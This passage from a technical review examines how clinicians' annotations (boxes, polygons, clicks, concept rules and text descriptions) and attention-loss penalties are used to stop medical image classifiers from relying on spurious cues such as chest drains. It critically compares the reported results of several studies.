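Suppose a heatmap has 16 squares. The radiologist's box covers six of them, the lesion occupies two of those six, and a drain occupies one square outside the box. Every highlighted square has the value 1. A "fill the box" penalty averages the difference between the heatmap and the box over all 16 squares.

| What the heatmap highlights | "Fill the box" penalty | "Stay inside" penalty |
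|---|---|---|
| The lesion only | 0.25 | 0 |
| The whole box | 0 | 0 |
| The lesion and the drain | 0.31 | 0.33 |

The filling rule ranks the heatmap that includes four squares of healthy tissue above the one that matches the lesion, and it barely distinguishes a model that uses the drain from one that doesn't. The other rule penalises only the use of the drain, so the model is free to find the lesion within the box.

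Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, compared both kinds of rule on everyday photographs. Their version of the "stay inside" rule kept the heatmaps on the objects even though the boxes included background. Rules that push for even coverage tended to give less detailed heatmaps. Boxes still helped when only 1% of the training images had them.

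Faruqui and Dubey tested their rule on 15,000 chest X-rays on which radiologists had boxed 14 kinds of abnormality. They compared each finding's heatmap only with the boxes for that finding, so highlighting an effusion did not count as correct when the model was predicting an enlarged heart. The share of the heatmap inside the right boxes rose from 14% to 63% for a convolutional network. For three transformers, a newer family of networks, it rose from 5–10% to 40–57%. The F1 score pooled over all findings changed much less, by between −0.014 and +0.037. Faruqui and Dubey trained each version once and did not try a filling rule, so the case against filling boxes on X-rays rests mainly on the reasoning and the photographs. Their method helped least when a box was far smaller than one cell of the heatmap.

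MEDebiaser uses a filling rule. Its attention loss is the average squared difference between the heatmap and the physician's mask, which would give the numbers in the middle column above. A loose mask would therefore do more harm in MEDebiaser than under the "stay inside" rule, which is a good reason to draw close outlines.

### MEDebiaser's test of annotation tools

Shi and colleagues chose polygons after a usability test in which people marked sample images with different tools. The tools included the polyline, a chain of straight lines suited to tracing vessels or the windpipe.

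| Tool | Average time | Accuracy (0–1) | Satisfaction (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 12.4 s | 0.78 | 3.2 |
| Polyline | 15.6 s | 0.71 | 3.0 |
| Polygon | 19.7 s | 0.92 | 4.5 |
| Brush | 20.5 s | 0.89 | 4.0 |

Polygons had the highest accuracy and satisfaction, but took 59% longer than boxes. Shi and colleagues do not report how many people took part, whether they were physicians, or which images they marked and how many. They also do not report the variation between participants, so the small lead of polygons over the brush could be due to chance.

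They also don't define accuracy. If it means the area shared by the mark and a careful outline, divided by the total area the two cover, boxes could not have scored much higher. A circle fills 79% of the smallest square around it, so even a perfect box around a round lesion would score 0.79. The 0.78 for boxes may therefore reflect the shape of the tool more than any carelessness. It is also weak evidence of how well a box would work under a rule that doesn't require the model to fill it.

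### Clicks and polygons in equal time

He and colleagues tested their tool with 16 students who had some experience of machine learning. The students corrected a classifier for photographs of airplanes and boats. Each spent 45 minutes on each of four conditions, which paired either clicks or polygons with either random or active selection. Active selection shows typical heatmaps first. The classifier's accuracy was 81.14% before any corrections.

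| Condition | Time per image | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Polygons, random selection | 8.66 s | 82.04% |
| Clicks, random selection | 6.68 s | 82.17% |
| Polygons, active selection | 7.32 s | 83.08% |
| Clicks, active selection | 5.31 s | 84.29% |

Clicks were clearly faster than polygons, but their effect on accuracy is less certain. Their lead was only 0.13 percentage points with random selection. With active selection it was 1.21 points, but the standard deviation between students was about 1.5 points. Changing how the system chose images made at least as much difference as changing the tool. Active selection raised accuracy by 1.04 points with polygons and 2.12 with clicks.

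The study's design may explain part of the lead. The polygon tool had no equivalent of the right click, so only students using clicks could reject a wrong region. Students also had to mark 256 images per round. At the average speeds with active selection, two rounds of marking would take about 45 minutes with clicks and 62 with polygons, so some students may have completed an extra round of fine-tuning with clicks.

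Twelve of the 16 students preferred clicks. One felt that drawing polygons did not use their knowledge at all. Some who preferred polygons argued that an exact outline would give higher accuracy for the same number of images. He et al. accept that this may be true, but their study fixed the time and let the number of images vary.

### Why the two studies favour different tools

Shi and colleagues scored the marks themselves, which favours a slow, exact tool. The study by He and colleagues allowed the same time for each tool and scored the classifier, which favours a tool that covers more images. Neither study compared clicks with boxes, and MEDebiaser's test did not include clicks.

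The choice between fast and exact marks depends on whether images or clinicians' hours are scarcer. ChestX-ray14 has only 227 images of hernia. At 19.7 seconds per image, a radiologist could outline them all in about 75 minutes, so a faster but less exact tool would save little time and waste rare examples. Outlining all 19,871 images of infiltration would take about 109 hours, so quick marks on many of them could well do more good than exact marks on a few.

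The subjects of the images differ too. An airplane has a sharp edge and an obvious centre, so a click on it leaves little doubt about what the student meant. An infiltration fades into normal lung. A click shows little of how far it extends, but to draw a polygon, the radiologist must mark an edge where there may not be one. He and colleagues expect clicks to work better for vague shapes, which are difficult to outline. But they tested only photographs, and a study of lung nodules suggests that vague shapes are hard to mark with clicks as well.

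### Masks that software drafts and clinicians edit

*Human and AI collaboration for pulmonary nodule segmentation* (Dong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) used clicks to produce full outlines. An annotator clicked inside a nodule on a CT scan, and the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose program for outlining objects, drafted a mask. The annotator then left-clicked any part the mask missed and right-clicked any part it wrongly included, and SAM redrew the mask.

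A senior radiologist, a medical student and three people without medical training tried the tool on scans from 1,179 patients. The radiologist taught the three laypeople for 90 minutes. Dong and colleagues measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is 1 when a mask matches the reference exactly and 0 when the two don't overlap. The average score was 0.85 after repeated clicks but 0.65 when annotators had to accept the first draft, so most drafts needed editing.

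Compared with drawing by hand, the tool cut the time by about 30% for the student and the laypeople but slightly slowed the radiologist. It improved everyone's accuracy, by 3.8% for the laypeople and by less than 1.5% for the other two. The tool failed most often on ground-glass nodules, which look like faint haze. The radiologist and the student could outline these well without help, but the laypeople often could not. Drafting software therefore seems to help least with diffuse findings, which are already difficult to outline with polygons.

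Time savings are larger for tasks in which a person would otherwise trace a structure through many slices of a scan. *BAT-RM* (2026) tested software that drafts outlines for planning cervical cancer radiotherapy. Experts' average time per case fell from 49.1 to 11.9 minutes, and junior clinicians' from 152.3 to 29.4. Experts edited an average of 0.4 slices per case and juniors 1.7. Accuracy also rose in every group, most among the juniors, which suggests that clinicians made few edits because the drafts were good rather than because they accepted them too readily.

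How much time a tool saves also depends on what it is compared with. In *IMVS* (2026), outlining the pancreas on a scan took 8.1 minutes by hand and 2.3 minutes with MedSAM, a version of SAM trained on medical images, a saving of 72%. However, skilled annotators don't usually start afresh on every slice. When they copied each outline to the next slice and edited it, they took 5.3 minutes, so MedSAM's saving was 57%.

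Other timings need similar care. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a critical review, notes that MedSAM's own timing study had few participants and used a fixed order. *MISeg-Agent* (2026) goes beyond drafting and suggests where an existing mask is wrong so that a person can review those places. It presents its times as background, not as a controlled comparison.

These studies measured how fast people can outline organs and lesions. They did not use the masks to stop a classifier from relying on a spurious cue, though drafted masks could still suit that purpose. If a classifier relies on the drain, a polygon saved from its heatmap will also contain the drain. Outlining the lesion with separate software avoids carrying over that mistake.

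### One rule for a whole dataset

Each mark described so far applies to one image. If a ruler appears in thousands of skin photographs, a dermatologist would rather tell the model once to ignore rulers. *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) made this possible by correcting concepts instead of regions.

1. The system groups images that have similar heatmaps and similar appearance. A person looks through the groups and names any cue that they share, such as rulers or dark corners.
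2. The person collects 70 images that show the cue and 70 that don't. A simple linear classifier learns to separate the two sets using the network's internal features. The direction that separates them becomes the "concept vector" for that cue.
3. The system does the same for 12 concepts that dermatologists use in diagnosis. It then describes every image by its score on each concept, and a new final layer predicts melanoma from those scores.
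4. The person writes one rule, such as "never use rulers". Further training penalises the model whenever a change in the ruler score would change its prediction.

An ordinary test set may not show the benefit of removing a cue, so Yan and colleagues built ConfDerm, a collection of 3,576 skin images in five parts. In each part, every training image of one class contains a particular cue, but that link does not hold in the test images. The accuracies below cover both classes and are averages of five runs.

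| Cue and the class that contains it | Original network | With concept scores, no rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corners, melanoma | 60.9% | 59.4% | 83.2% |
| Hairs, benign | 64.3% | 64.3% | 74.9% |
| Dark borders, benign | 72.1% | 73.4% | 75.9% |
| Rulers, benign | 77.9% | 77.9% | 80.4% |
| Air pockets, melanoma | 60.6% | 60.4% | 62.2% |

The concept scores alone made almost no difference, so the improvement came from the human rule. In the test set for dark corners, the original network recognised only 23.5% of the melanomas, and the corrected one recognised 85.0%. The gain for rulers is doubtful because results varied by more than six points between runs, and the gain for air pockets was less than two points. These tests are also more extreme than most hospital data, because every training image of the affected class contained the cue.

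A rule about a concept can apply to a feature that fills the whole image, such as skin tone. Yan and colleagues gave a model a rule to ignore dark skin, then tested the model on a separate set of photographs. For patients with the darkest skin, the AUC rose from 0.579 to 0.600. That increase is about as large as the variation between runs, and the model still did little better than guessing for these patients.

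Sorting 140 images into two piles takes far less work than outlining thousands of rulers. However, a person still has to recognise the cue, and the cue has to be something the model should always ignore. For example, a rule against infiltration would not suit a classifier that confuses infiltration with effusion. The concept scores may also overlap, so some information about a banned cue could still reach the prediction through the other scores.

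### Instructions in words

In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026), an expert describes each diagnosis in words. The description of a malignant skin lesion, for example, mentions asymmetry, irregular borders and several colours. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text, then uses the descriptions to mark individual images.

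The system first selects the training images on which the classifier is most confident. Active learning usually does the reverse, but Koebler and colleagues reason that models learn spurious cues more easily than real signs of disease. The approach worked on their knee X-rays, some of which carried an L or R to show which knee it was. The letter appeared in 56% of the images selected for high confidence, 25% of a random selection and 2% of those selected for low confidence.

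For each selected image, the system divides the classifier's heatmap into seven regions. The vision-language model GPT-4o receives the image, a map of the regions and the expert's description, and classifies each region as relevant or irrelevant. The irrelevant regions become a mask, so the expert does not have to draw anything. Further training then penalises the classifier for responding to changes inside the mask.

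Koebler and colleagues built a strong spurious cue into two medical datasets. In the skin images, half of the benign lesions had a coloured bandage nearby, compared with ten of the 1,800 malignant ones. In the knee X-rays, half of the healthy knees had a letter, compared with 2.5% of those with osteoarthritis. In the test images, the cues were equally common in both classes. They measured accuracy for each combination of diagnosis and cue, and reported the average and the worst group's accuracy. The supplement to *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* gives these figures, averaged over seven runs for the two corrected versions.

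| Model | Skin, average | Skin, worst group | Knee, average | Knee, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.0% | 23.0% | 58.8% | 3.0% |
| Corrected through descriptions | 74.9% | 44.6% | 59.5% | 19.1% |
| Trained on equal-sized groups | 63.8% | 50.9% | 48.7% | 34.6% |

The descriptions helped the worst group without lowering the average. Training on equal-sized groups, a standard remedy that discards images from the larger groups, helped the worst group more but lowered the average by about ten points. Like other forms of rebalancing, it also needs labels for the cue. Neither method made the knee classifier usable. Even after correction through descriptions, it misclassified about four in five of the arthritic knees that had a letter, whereas random guessing between the two possible answers would misclassify about half.

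Besides the descriptions, the system had help from GPT-4o's prompts, which are in the supplement and identify bandages and the letters L and R as spurious. The results therefore show that the system can find a cue that someone has already named, but they are weaker evidence that it could discover an unknown one. GPT-4o could not judge which parts of the knee mattered, so on those images it rejected only the regions that contained a letter. Koebler and colleagues acknowledge that some experts may struggle to describe what they have learned to recognise by experience.

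In a user study, 18 people with a background in data science agreed with GPT-4o's choice of irrelevant regions 88% of the time. They were familiar with medical imaging, but the paper does not describe them as clinicians. On the knee images, GPT-4o correctly rejected 87% of the regions that contained a letter, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini rejected only 42%.

GPT-5 rejected all of them, but this raised the gain for the worst group only from 16 to 20 points. That group's accuracy started at 3%, so about three quarters of it is still misclassified. Missed letters can't explain those errors, so the way the classifier learns from the marks probably matters more.

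## Retraining the model on the corrections

Clinicians' marks have no effect on a classifier until engineers train it on them. Most methods turn each mark into a mask at the resolution of the heatmap, with a 1 in every cell that the mark covers and a 0 elsewhere. They then add a second term to the quantity that training reduces:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × attention loss

The prediction loss compares the model's probabilities with the labels. For a finding that is present, it is usually −log p, where p is the predicted probability. The attention loss compares the heatmap with the mask and is weighted by λ.

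In the drain image, the model gives pneumothorax a probability of 0.98, so the prediction loss is only 0.02 and more training on the label would barely change the model. But if the whole heatmap lies outside the mask, the attention loss can be as high as 1. With λ at 1, the attention loss then makes up nearly all of the total loss, so training changes the filters mainly to move the heatmap.

### Setting the weight

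If λ were 0.001, the attention term for the drain image would be a twentieth of the prediction loss, and the model would probably keep relying on the drain. A very high λ makes the model predict poorly. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, found that a model did no better than random guessing once the attention term was much larger than the prediction loss. A model that gives the same answer for every image relies on no region, so its attention term is zero whichever region is penalized.

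*Fine-tuning of explainable CNNs for skin lesion classification based on dermatologists' feedback* (Kadir, Nunnari and Sonntag, 2023) compared the extremes on skin images, using existing masks in place of dermatologists' corrections. Overlap here is the area that the heatmap and the mask share, divided by the total area they cover together.

| Loss used in fine-tuning | Average sensitivity | Overlap |
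|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.70 | 0.127 |
| Attention only | 0.66 | 0.18 |

Sensitivity fell by only four points when fine-tuning did not use the labels, perhaps because the model had already learned to classify lesions. Using both losses kept sensitivity at 0.70, but the heatmaps still overlapped little with the masks.

Choosing λ by accuracy on the validation set, as engineers normally do for such settings, would favour a value that is too low, because the validation images usually contain the same spurious cue as the training images. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the two terms are about the same size, and *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) repeats this advice. In Ross and colleagues' tests, a tenfold mismatch made little difference to accuracy. The right value depends on the units of the attention loss, and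 they used 1,000 in most experiments.

Rao and colleagues saved the model at many points in training and kept every version that no other version beat on both classification and heatmap quality. People then choose among these versions and can see how much accuracy they would give up for a better heatmap.

### Penalties on gradients and contributions

Ross and colleagues applied their penalty directly to the pixels. Their mask A is 1 where the model should not look and 0 elsewhere. For one image, the attention loss is:

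penalty = Σ_d [A_d × ∂(Σ_k log p_k)/∂x_d]²

The derivative measures how much the sum of the log probabilities over all classes k changes when pixel d becomes slightly brighter. Suppose it is 0.3 for a pixel on the drain and 0.5 for a pixel in the lung. The drain pixel adds 0.3², or 0.09, to the penalty because it is inside the forbidden area, while the lung pixel is outside it and adds nothing.

This penalty only discourages the model from using the wrong regions. Ross and colleagues chose not to reward large gradients in the right regions, because a confident model's output hardly changes when a single pixel changes.

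They tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without the penalty, the network's test accuracy was 55%. With it, accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on ordinary digits.

An experiment on tiny coloured images suggests that how engineers feed in the marks also matters. Two rules fitted the labels equally well, and the marks were meant to move the network from one to the other. This took about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the dataset, but 50 were enough when every batch (the group of images the computer processes before each adjustment) included some marked ones. If a radiologist marks 50 X-rays out of thousands, engineers may get more from them by including some in every batch.

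Ross and colleagues also tried a version that needs no annotations at the start. They trained one model, masked whatever it relied on most, and trained a second model with a penalty for using the same things. The second digit model ignored the grey square and reached normal accuracy. An expert could then choose between the two. When they repeated the process to train more models, some of the last ones relied on the square again.

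Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, penalised contributions instead of gradients. Their method splits a class score into the part that comes from a chosen group of pixels and the part that comes from everything else. For example, a pneumothorax score of 3.0 might split into 2.2 from the drain and 0.8 from the rest of the image. The person sets a target for the group, such as zero for a drain, and the penalty is the distance from that target. (The real method first converts these scores to a scale like that of probabilities.)

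They tested this on skin images in which about half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch nearby and none of the malignant ones did. Software found the patches by their colour, so nobody had to outline them. The results below are averages of three runs.

| Training | AUC, test images without patches | AUC, all test images |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Training images with patches removed | 0.88 | 0.93 |
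| Contribution penalty | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.86 |

The contribution penalty helped slightly, but it did only a little better than deleting the images with patches. The gradient penalty may have done poorly partly because it used so much memory that Rieger and colleagues had to run it with small batches and could not try many settings.

The kind of cue also affects which penalty works. On digits with a grey square in the corner, gradient penalties reached 99.0% accuracy and contribution penalties 97.2%. In another test, each digit had its own colour in training, and the colours were inverted in the test images. The network scored 0.2% both without a penalty and with a gradient penalty, but 31.0% with a contribution penalty. The colour covered the digit itself, so there was no wrong region to penalise. Rieger and colleagues instead penalised the contributions of single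 pixels, which carry colour but not shape. Differences between hospitals' X-ray machines are more like the colour than the grey square, which is closer to a drain.

A penalty also applies only to the cue that someone has named. The network that Rieger and colleagues trained to ignore patches still learned to use rulers, which in a rough count appeared in 13% of the malignant skin images and 5% of the benign ones.

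### Which parts of the heatmap each loss changes

The MEDebiaser system and the method of Faruqui and Dubey apply an attention loss to a Grad-CAM heatmap, but they train the model toward different targets. Suppose a heatmap has four cells with values 1.0, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.2, and the mask covers only the third.

The average squared difference that MEDebiaser uses is:

[(1.0 − 0)² + (0.6 − 0)² + (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)²] / 4 = 1.44 / 4 = 0.36

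Faruqui and Dubey's loss drops the fourth cell, which is below 0.5, and takes the share of the rest that lies outside the mask:

1 − 0.8 / (1.0 + 0.6 + 0.8) = 0.67

The derivative of each loss with respect to a cell shows whether training raises or lowers that cell's value, and how strongly. The table also includes two losses from Rao and colleagues' comparison. One sums the squared values outside the mask, adapting Ross and colleagues' penalty to heatmaps. The other takes the negative logarithm of the values inside the mask. The calculation omits the rescaling of each heatmap, which in practice makes the cells' values depend on one another.

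| Loss | Value | Cell 1 (1.0) | Cell 2 (0.6) | Cell 3 (0.8, in mask) | Cell 4 (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared difference | 0.36 | down, 0.50 | down, 0.30 | up, 0.10 | down, 0.10 |
| Share outside | 0.67 | down, 0.14 | down, 0.14 | up, 0.28 | none |
| Outside only | 1.40 | down, 2.00 | down, 1.20 | none | down, 0.40 |
| Inside only | 0.22 | none | none | up, 1.25 | none |

The strengths can be compared only within a row, because λ multiplies the whole row. The squared difference pushes hardest on the cell furthest from its target, here the bright first cell. It also raises every cell in the mask towards 1, including any healthy tissue inside a loose outline. The outside share pushes equally on the first two cells and most strongly on the third. The inside-only loss would be a poor choice for the drain image, because it does not penalise the model for using the drain.

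Faruqui and Dubey's threshold could let a model keep some of its reliance on a drain without any penalty. Suppose training lowered the first two cells to 0.49 and raised the third to 1.0. The outside share would be zero, although 54% of the heatmap's total would still lie outside the mask.

### A separate mask for each finding

A chest X-ray might show an effusion on the right and an infiltration on the left. If training used one combined mask for both, the effusion heatmap could sit entirely on the infiltration without penalty, which would reward the confusion between co-occurring findings that the correction is supposed to fix. With a separate mask for each finding, the same heatmap would have an outside share of 1. Faruqui and Dubey's boxes are separate for each finding, and in Shi and colleagues' MEDebiaser, physicians select a label and draw polygons for it.

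When each finding has its own mask, each also needs its own heatmap, and every heatmap requires another backward pass through the network. To reduce this computation, Rao and colleagues randomly picked one of an image's labels each time the image came up in training and applied the attention loss only to that label. Their models still learned to focus on the marked objects.

Faruqui and Dubey combine the heatmap penalties by averaging within each finding first and then across findings, so a rare finding still affects training. Suppose a batch has nine pneumothorax heatmaps with a penalty of 0.2 each and one hernia heatmap with a penalty of 0.9. The plain average is 0.27, and hernia accounts for a third of it. Averaging within each finding first gives 0.55, and hernia accounts for more than four fifths of that.

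In MEDebiaser, the weight of the attention loss also depends on how often each label occurs. Shi and colleagues say the weight is "proportionally tailored" to that frequency but give no formula, so anyone rebuilding the system would have to guess it. If the weight were directly proportional to frequency, infiltration would get nearly 90 times the weight of hernia. They more likely mean that rare labels get more weight, since the system is meant to help with rare findings.

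Faruqui and Dubey apply the attention loss only where a finding is present and has a box, so an X-ray with a drain but no pneumothorax contributes nothing to that loss. If the model raises a false alarm on that image, only the prediction loss can correct it.

### Why training on a heatmap needs second-order gradients

Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by a weight, which is a gradient. In the earlier pneumothorax example, the map that responds to tubes had a weight of 0.5 and a value of 4 over the drain, so the heatmap value there was 2.0. Training can lower the heatmap value by making the filters respond less to tubes, which lowers the 4, or by making the pneumothorax score depend less on the tube map, which lowers the 0.5.

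The second change is closer to what the radiologist wants, because the network may need to recognise tubes for other purposes. To make this change using the attention loss, the computer has to calculate how changing the network's settings would affect the 0.5. The 0.5 is already a gradient, so this requires a second-order gradient, which is the gradient of a gradient.

Faruqui and Dubey calculated second-order gradients for EfficientNet-B1, their convolutional network. For their three transformers, they treated the Grad-CAM weights as fixed numbers, so the attention loss could change the features, but only the prediction loss could change how the later layers used them.

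Rieger and colleagues estimate that even the simplest gradient penalty more than doubles the memory needed for training, because it requires calculating a gradient of a gradient. Their contribution scores avoid this calculation because the computer obtains them as data moves forward through the network. In their own small test, however, the contribution penalty took 17.1 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 11.2 for the gradient penalty, and used more memory. They report that the contribution penalty becomes much more efficient when engineers freeze the early layers and train only the last few, which is common when a hospital adapts an existing model.

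### Adding altered copies instead

Teso and Kersting's CAIPI leaves the loss unchanged and adds copies of the marked image with the irrelevant part altered. To see why this can work, suppose a simple classifier computes the pneumothorax score as a × (lung signs) + b × (drain). If an X-ray has a value of 1 for both, its score is a + b, while a copy without the drain has a score of a. If both images must have the same score, b must be zero. Training on copies rarely makes the scores exactly equal, but it pushes b toward zero.

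The software can fill the marked area with random values, a fixed value, or the same area from another training image of the same class. The last option could be a mistake when the marked area contains a chest drain, because another pneumothorax image may well have a drain in the same place.

CAIPI works with any kind of classifier and needs no gradients of gradients. In Teso and Kersting's test with clothing pictures, using several copies per image worked about as well as a gradient penalty. But the classifier must be able to represent the rule that the corrections point to. In another test, they compared two versions of a simple classifier. The copies clearly helped the version that favoured rules depending on few features, as the right rule did, but had little effect on the other.

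Kadir and colleagues object that CAIPI needs extra storage and computing power and requires engineers to keep the original training data. Their own method fine-tunes on new images and the feedback about them, which would suit a hospital that received a finished model without its data. CAIPI's altered copies could also introduce a new cue. If clinicians mark drains only in pneumothorax images, every copy with a patch of noise will be labeled pneumothorax, and the model may learn to associate noise with the disease. The clothing test avoided this problem because every training image, whatever its class, got altered copies.

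### How strongly a box can move a heatmap

Faruqui and Dubey's *Learning from the Right Regions* shows how the weight affects both the heatmaps and the predictions. They took 15,000 X-rays with boxes for 14 findings from the public VinDr-CXR collection, and used 12,000 for training, 1,500 for validation and 1,500 for testing. They trained each of four networks with the weight at zero and at ten levels from 0.1 to 1.0, for 44 runs in total.

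The table gives the share of the whole heatmap that fell inside the correct boxes, including the weak values that the loss excludes. The F1 score pools the predictions for all findings.

| Network | Share inside, weight 0 | Share inside, weight 0.1 | Share inside, weight 1.0 | F1, weight 0 | F1, weight 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.140 | 0.553 | 0.625 | 0.690 | 0.692 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.052 | 0.433 | 0.551 | 0.617 | 0.654 |
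| ViT-B/32 | 0.060 | 0.422 | 0.403 | 0.632 | 0.618 |
| Swin-B | 0.095 | 0.446 | 0.570 | 0.683 | 0.699 |

Most of the improvement in the heatmaps came at the lowest weight. EfficientNet-B1 made 85% of its gain by a weight of 0.1. A strong penalty therefore seems unnecessary, and it may even do harm. At a weight of 1.0, precision for ViT-B/32 fell from 0.675 to 0.561, and its heatmaps were worse than at some lower weights, where the share of the heatmap inside the boxes reached 0.552.

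The changes in classification are much harder to interpret. Each network's F1 score varied by about 0.02 to 0.04 among the ten non-zero weights, and the differences between no guidance and full guidance were no larger than that. With only one run per configuration, any of these differences could be due to chance. A second measure, which counts rare and common findings equally, rose for three networks and fell slightly for ViT-B/32.

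The effect on the heatmaps is far too large to be chance, but the test measured what training had rewarded, which was how well Grad-CAM heatmaps fell inside the boxes. Faruqui and Dubey say that this does not establish that the heatmaps reflect what causes the predictions, or that another explanation method would give the same result. The experiment also had no external test.

The networks could also reduce the penalty without finding every lesion, because it does not require the heatmap to fill the mask. If a patient has fluid around both lungs, a heatmap that highlights only the right side lies fully inside the boxes and has a penalty of zero. In the test, the share of the heatmap inside the boxes rose much more consistently than the share of boxes that contained any strong highlighting, which fell slightly for EfficientNet-B1 at some weights.

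Faruqui and Dubey's earlier *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) covered one finding at a time. They trained 224 versions of a convolutional network, one for each combination of seven findings, eight loss designs and four weights. Here too, the weight controlled a trade-off between how well the heatmap reached the marked areas and how well it stayed inside them. The memory Grad-CAM needed during training limited them to 12 images per batch.

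That study also compared heatmaps for the raw class scores with heatmaps for the probabilities, and the raw scores gave more accurate and stable ones. With two classes, the gradient of the difference between the probabilities equals the gradient of the difference between the raw scores times a positive number. Rescaling the heatmap to run from 0 to 1 should cancel that number, so rounding errors may explain the different results. The number shrinks as the model becomes more confident, from 0.04 at a probability of 0.98 to 0.0002 at 0.9999, and rounding may distort heatmap values that small. That would be a good reason to use raw scores on confident predictions such as the drain image.

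### Combining human marks with a rule that needs none

Boxes for 12,000 X-rays are a great deal of work. Shu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Explanation-Guided Learning for Transformer-Based Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, try to rely less on human marks by adding a rule that the computer can apply to any image. Their total loss has three parts:

total loss = prediction loss + α × human-mask loss + β × similarity loss

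The human-mask loss falls as the heatmap and the expert's mask overlap more, and it adds a penalty for highlighting outside the mask. The similarity loss compares the heatmaps for every pair of findings, without using masks, and penalises pairs that look alike, on the assumption that different diseases should have different evidence.

The measure is cosine similarity, which is 0 when two heatmaps share no highlighted cells and 1 when they have the same pattern. Suppose the effusion heatmap has values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0 in three cells, and the consolidation heatmap has 0.6, 0.8 and 0. Their similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.96, so the penalty is high. If the consolidation heatmap moved entirely to the third cell, the similarity would be 0. The method takes its heatmaps directly from layers inside a transformer instead of calculating them with Grad-CAM, so it doesn't need second-order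 gradients.

Shu and colleagues tested the method on four findings, using a subset of ChestX-ray14 in which experts had marked the abnormalities. They used 3,025 images for training and validation and 553 for testing. The figures are means and standard deviations over five runs. The last column is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 100% when all predictions are right and about 0 for random guessing.

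| Training | AUC | F1 | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human masks and similarity rule | 89.3 ± 0.7% | 69.4 ± 1.9% | 58.3 ± 2.5% |
| Similarity rule only | 89.3 ± 1.0% | 67.6 ± 1.2% | 56.5 ± 1.6% |
| Human masks only | 88.4 ± 0.2% | 66.9 ± 1.2% | 56.3 ± 1.0% |

The basic network, trained with neither rule, had an AUC of 88.1% and a Matthews correlation of 57.5%. Human masks alone therefore barely changed the AUC and may have slightly lowered the correlation. The similarity rule accounted for the gain in AUC, which was the same with and without masks. Adding masks to the similarity rule raised F1 by 1.8 points, about as much as the results varied between runs.

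The similarity rule can fail to correct spurious cues. A pneumothorax heatmap centered on a chest drain looks nothing like an effusion heatmap at the base of the lung, so the rule would not change it. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that training without human guidance can encourage shortcuts, and they see the masks as the safeguard. The rule could also push heatmaps apart when they should overlap, since consolidation and effusion can appear in the same part of the lung.

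Shu and colleagues compared training with all the masks to training with none. They did not test anything in between, such as masks for one image in ten, so the results don't show how many masks a hospital could do without.

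## What a small number of corrections changed

When Faruqui and Dubey trained on a box for every marked abnormality, their model's heatmaps matched the experts' boxes better and its accuracy stayed comparable. Few hospitals can spare clinicians to draw that many boxes. MEDebiaser and several similar systems are instead designed for a clinician to correct perhaps 100 images, 20, or even two.

### MEDebiaser's 100 chest X-rays

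Shi and colleagues sampled about a tenth of ChestX-ray14, roughly 11,200 images, keeping the proportions of the findings and their combinations. They used 80% of the sample for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. After the first round of training, physicians reviewed the model's predictions and heatmaps for the validation and test images. They picked 100 images, concentrating on pleural thickening (a thickened lining around the lung) because it is rare and the model often got it wrong, and drew polygons around every relevant finding.

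Shi and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the model on the same 100 extra images. One copy learned from the labels alone, and the other also learned from the polygons through the attention loss. This is a sensible comparison because the copies differed only in whether they used the polygons.

A second experiment varied the number of images and how physicians chose them. "Focused" images were chosen for pleural thickening.

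| Fine-tuning | AUC | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.613 | 0.129 | 0.306 | 0.182 |
| 100 focused images, labels only | 0.613 | 0.140 | 0.320 | 0.195 |
| 100 focused images, labels and polygons | 0.675 | 0.160 | 0.375 | 0.224 |
| 50 focused images, labels and polygons | 0.620 | 0.138 | 0.312 | 0.191 |
| 100 random images, labels and polygons | 0.631 | 0.141 | 0.323 | 0.196 |
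| 50 random images, labels and polygons | 0.610 | 0.131 | 0.295 | 0.181 |

The polygons raised the AUC by 0.062, while the labels alone left it unchanged. The figures for 100 focused images with polygons are identical in both experiments, so the second experiment is not an independent replication of the first.

### What about 34 positive test images can show

ChestX-ray14 has 3,385 images labelled with pleural thickening, or 3.0% of the total. A test set of about 1,120 images with the same proportion would contain about 34 such images. On that assumption, the original model would have found about 10 of them and the corrected model about 13, so the gain in recall is two or three images. False alarms would have fallen from about 70 to 67. The corrected model would still miss about 21, and about five out of six of its flags would be wrong.

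The AUC draws on the ranking of every test image, but it also depends on those 34. The usual formula gives each AUC in the table a standard error of about 0.05, nearly as large as the gain. Because both models were tested on the same images, the difference between their AUCs is probably less uncertain than it would be with two separate test sets. But Shi and colleagues do not publish enough to calculate that uncertainty. They also report no repeated runs or error bars, so readers cannot tell how much the AUC would change if the same model were fine-tuned again from a different random starting point.

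The results in the table also suggest that chance played a part. The first 50 focused images raised the AUC by 0.007 and the next 50 by 0.055, although one would normally expect the first corrections to help most. Adding 100 random X-rays raised the AUC by 0.018, even though only about three of them would typically show pleural thickening.

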